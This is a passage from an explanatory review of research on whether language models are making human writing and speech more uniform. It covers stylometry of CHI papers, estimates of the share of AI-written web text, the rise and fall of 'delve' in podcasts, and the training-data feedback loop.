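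| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Reading ease (lower means harder) | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| References to the authors, such as "we", per 10,000 words | 176.6 | 152.8 |
| Hedges, such as "may", per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The first four measures changed more than they had between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Hedging and variation in sentence length hardly changed.

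Papers could each use a wider vocabulary and still become more alike, if they all changed in the same way. The wider vocabulary within papers, which Kosch and colleagues treat as evidence against homogenisation, therefore doesn't rule it out. This happened on a small scale in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the suggestions raised the variety of the Indians' vocabulary to the Americans' level and so made the two groups more alike.

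Counting the phrases that different papers share is a better test. In the decade before 2021, between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent of the four-word phrases in each year's sample of 25 papers appeared in at least two of those papers. The figure rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39 per cent in 2026. The rise was small, and it began with papers submitted in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The measure is also easy to get wrong. An early version counted phrases from the publisher's copyright notice, which was in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020.

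Words started getting longer in 2021 or 2022, again before these authors could have used ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change already under way. The conference also abolished page limits in 2021 and more than doubled in size over the next five years. The study can't separate the effects of AI from those of longer papers and new authors.

AI editing doesn't explain one of the changes very well. The share of content words (those that aren't function words) rose at CHI, but *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which compared human drafts with AI-edited versions, found that editing lowered it. The two studies used different texts, so the mismatch needs explaining but doesn't rule out AI editing as a cause.

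Style can also converge without ideas doing so. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that programmers' submissions grew more alike in how they expressed a solution, but the solutions themselves did not converge as much. After ChatGPT's release, programmers also increasingly chose 42 as the random seed, the number that sets a program's sequence of random choices. Other numbers would have worked just as well, so better programming doesn't explain the trend.

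Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, compared messages by 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. They classed 18 per cent of the users as becoming more like AI text in style, 21 per cent as resisting or moving away from it, and 41 per cent as changing only moderately. The rest fitted no group. On average, messages became more AI-like until mid-2023, then moved partway back. Doshi and Li suggest that people began to avoid a stigmatised style, but they didn't ask the users, and people's styles drift over any two-year period.

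### How much text involves AI

How much AI could have changed published writing depends on how much of it AI helps to produce. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that share from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used two AI detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare.

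*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects earlier estimates for press releases, biomedical abstracts and peer reviews. The table combines these with the web estimates and a newspaper figure that Visokay and colleagues cite.

| Type of text | Date | Estimated share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% of pages |
| Web pages in English only | August 2026 | 33% of pages |
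| Web pages on .com sites | August 2026 | 29.5% of pages |
| Web pages on .edu and .gov sites | August 2026 | About 6% of pages |
| US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | About 9% of articles |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of the text |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | About 14% of the text |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Peer reviews for AI conferences | 2023–2024 | 6.5–16.9% of the text |

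The figures from 2023 to 2025 are probably too low for late 2026. The share on the web has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

Even for the web, estimates differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. Its overall result for July, reported in The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), was about a third of what Visokay and colleagues found for English pages. Pew counted pages with strong signs of AI authorship and did not correct for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues did correct for errors, and they also aimed to include text that AI had only edited. Pew found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 per cent of the pages gave a publication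 date.

None of these estimates covers private emails or messages, where a recipient is most likely to care whether the sender sounds like themselves.

### Words that spread into speech

If a word typical of ChatGPT becomes more common in print, people may have adopted it, or ChatGPT may have written more of the text. Either could explain the increase reported in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026). In news writing, words associated with AI became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose by 15 per cent on average, while use of comparable words fell by 4.5 per cent.

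Unscripted speech avoids most of this problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classed as spontaneous. The version of the paper cited here includes data up to April 2026. To identify the words that GPT models favour, they had the models edit texts from before ChatGPT and counted which words the models added, and "delve" ranked first.

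A rise in a word's use after November 2022 would not by itself show that ChatGPT caused it. Talk of the pandemic faded over the same period, and words such as "gpu" spread as more people discussed machine learning. ChatGPT might also have favoured words that were already becoming fashionable.

Yakura and colleagues therefore compared each word that GPT models favour with a combination of words that the models neither favour nor avoid. They chose the combination so that its use had followed the same course as the favoured word's before the release, then used it to predict the favoured word's later use. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" occurred in 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted (for example, 1.44 per cent of episodes instead of 1 per cent). The excess was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and in sports podcasts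 "delve" was slightly less common than predicted.

The pattern extends beyond one word, since 28 of the 36 words that GPT models favour most rose relative to their comparisons, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no rise at those dates, so the words were probably not already becoming more common. The program that identified spontaneous speech was right only about 90 per cent of the time, so some speakers may have prepared with ChatGPT or read from notes.

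An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. They played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Users also pick up a chatbot's wording during a conversation, but here the effect continued for at least a few minutes afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether it lasts longer.

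The rise of "delve" didn't last. Its use in podcasts fell from mid-2024, and by the last months of the data it was 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology. In CHI papers, it rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid a word they associated with AI, and that newer models also used it less. Kosch and colleagues give more weight to the change in models, because other well-known AI words stayed common in the papers. "Underscore", for instance, became ten times as frequent in them between 2022 and 2026. It declined in the podcasts, so a word can spread in print without entering people's speech.

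Some people used these words long before ChatGPT did. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* discusses the claim that ChatGPT got "delve" from Nigerian English, and how treating the word as a sign of AI makes speakers of African Englishes seem like machines. A Nigerian applicant who writes "delve" may therefore face the penalty for suspected AI use without having used AI.

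The podcast study shows that a model can influence how people talk, but it doesn't show that they talk more alike. Words that GPT models avoid did not become correspondingly rarer, so these data show no sign that speakers gave up part of their vocabulary.

### Older standards, outsiders and personal tools

A measured fall in variety is not a harm in itself. Schools, style guides and spellcheckers also make writing more uniform, often deliberately, and a newspaper has good reason to want consistent spelling. If abstracts vary less in complexity because fewer of them are unreadable, readers benefit.

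But a newspaper's style guide covers only that newspaper, while the same chatbot may edit its articles, its rivals' articles and a reporter's message to a friend. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting, in which a few sources reached a large public. In their simulation, a word spread much further if the user committed to it was well connected rather than an ordinary member of the network, and it reached people who had no direct contact with that user. Real users can choose among several chatbots, and the history of "delve" suggests they can turn against a word.

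A common style can help outsiders, such as researchers who write in a second language. The benefit depends on whose style becomes the common one, since models treat varieties of English unequally. Kosch and colleagues point out that when reviewers' idea of normal academic writing changes, newcomers and second-language writers bear most of the burden of keeping up.

Personalised tools might restore some variety. Trott contrasts homogenisation with the possibility that each person's language drifts towards a private style, with models translating between people. Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask for samples of a user's work and adapt their suggestions, though they didn't test this. Attempts to imitate Amazon reviewers mostly failed, which is discouraging. A personalised tool would also have to let its user's style change, because one that learned only from old emails could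 keep a person writing as they did years ago.

### The training loop

Models learn from text on the web, and models write a growing part of that text. Sourati et al. and Agarwal et al. both warn of a loop in which each generation of models learns from prose that the last one made more uniform, then makes people's writing more uniform still. Neither study tests the loop, but there is evidence for some of its steps.

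The first link, from models to the texts people write with them, has experimental support. The second, from those texts to the web, is also well established, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about a quarter of pages. Developers train models on filtered text from Common Crawl, but how much AI prose reaches a new model depends on the filter. The most widely linked sites have AI text on 11.6 per cent of their pages, compared with 27.5 per cent for the least linked.

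The text used to train a new model can affect its style. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite experiments in which models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lost the rarer kinds of text, an effect called model collapse. They also cite research that found developers can avoid collapse by adding generated text to human text instead of replacing the human text. The web is closer to adding than replacing, since human pages remain in the archive, though a growing share of new pages involves AI.

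Post-training complicates this link because much of a chatbot's default style comes from that stage. Even if a base model learned from more uniform prose, developers could still change how the finished assistant writes. GPT-5, for example, has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models, even though the web had filled with those models' prose by then. Post-training could also narrow the style of a model that had learned from varied text.

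Liapis and Panagopoulos also describe a social loop that needs no retraining, in which people read a model's phrasing, reuse it and make it normal for others, including people who never use a chatbot. The podcast study and the "mug" experiment support the first step, in which a model's phrasing enters a person's speech. The later steps, in which the phrasing passes between people until a community's range of expression narrows, remain untested. To test the training loop, researchers still need to train base models on text from before and after ChatGPT, keep everything else the same, and compare how much the models' writing varies.
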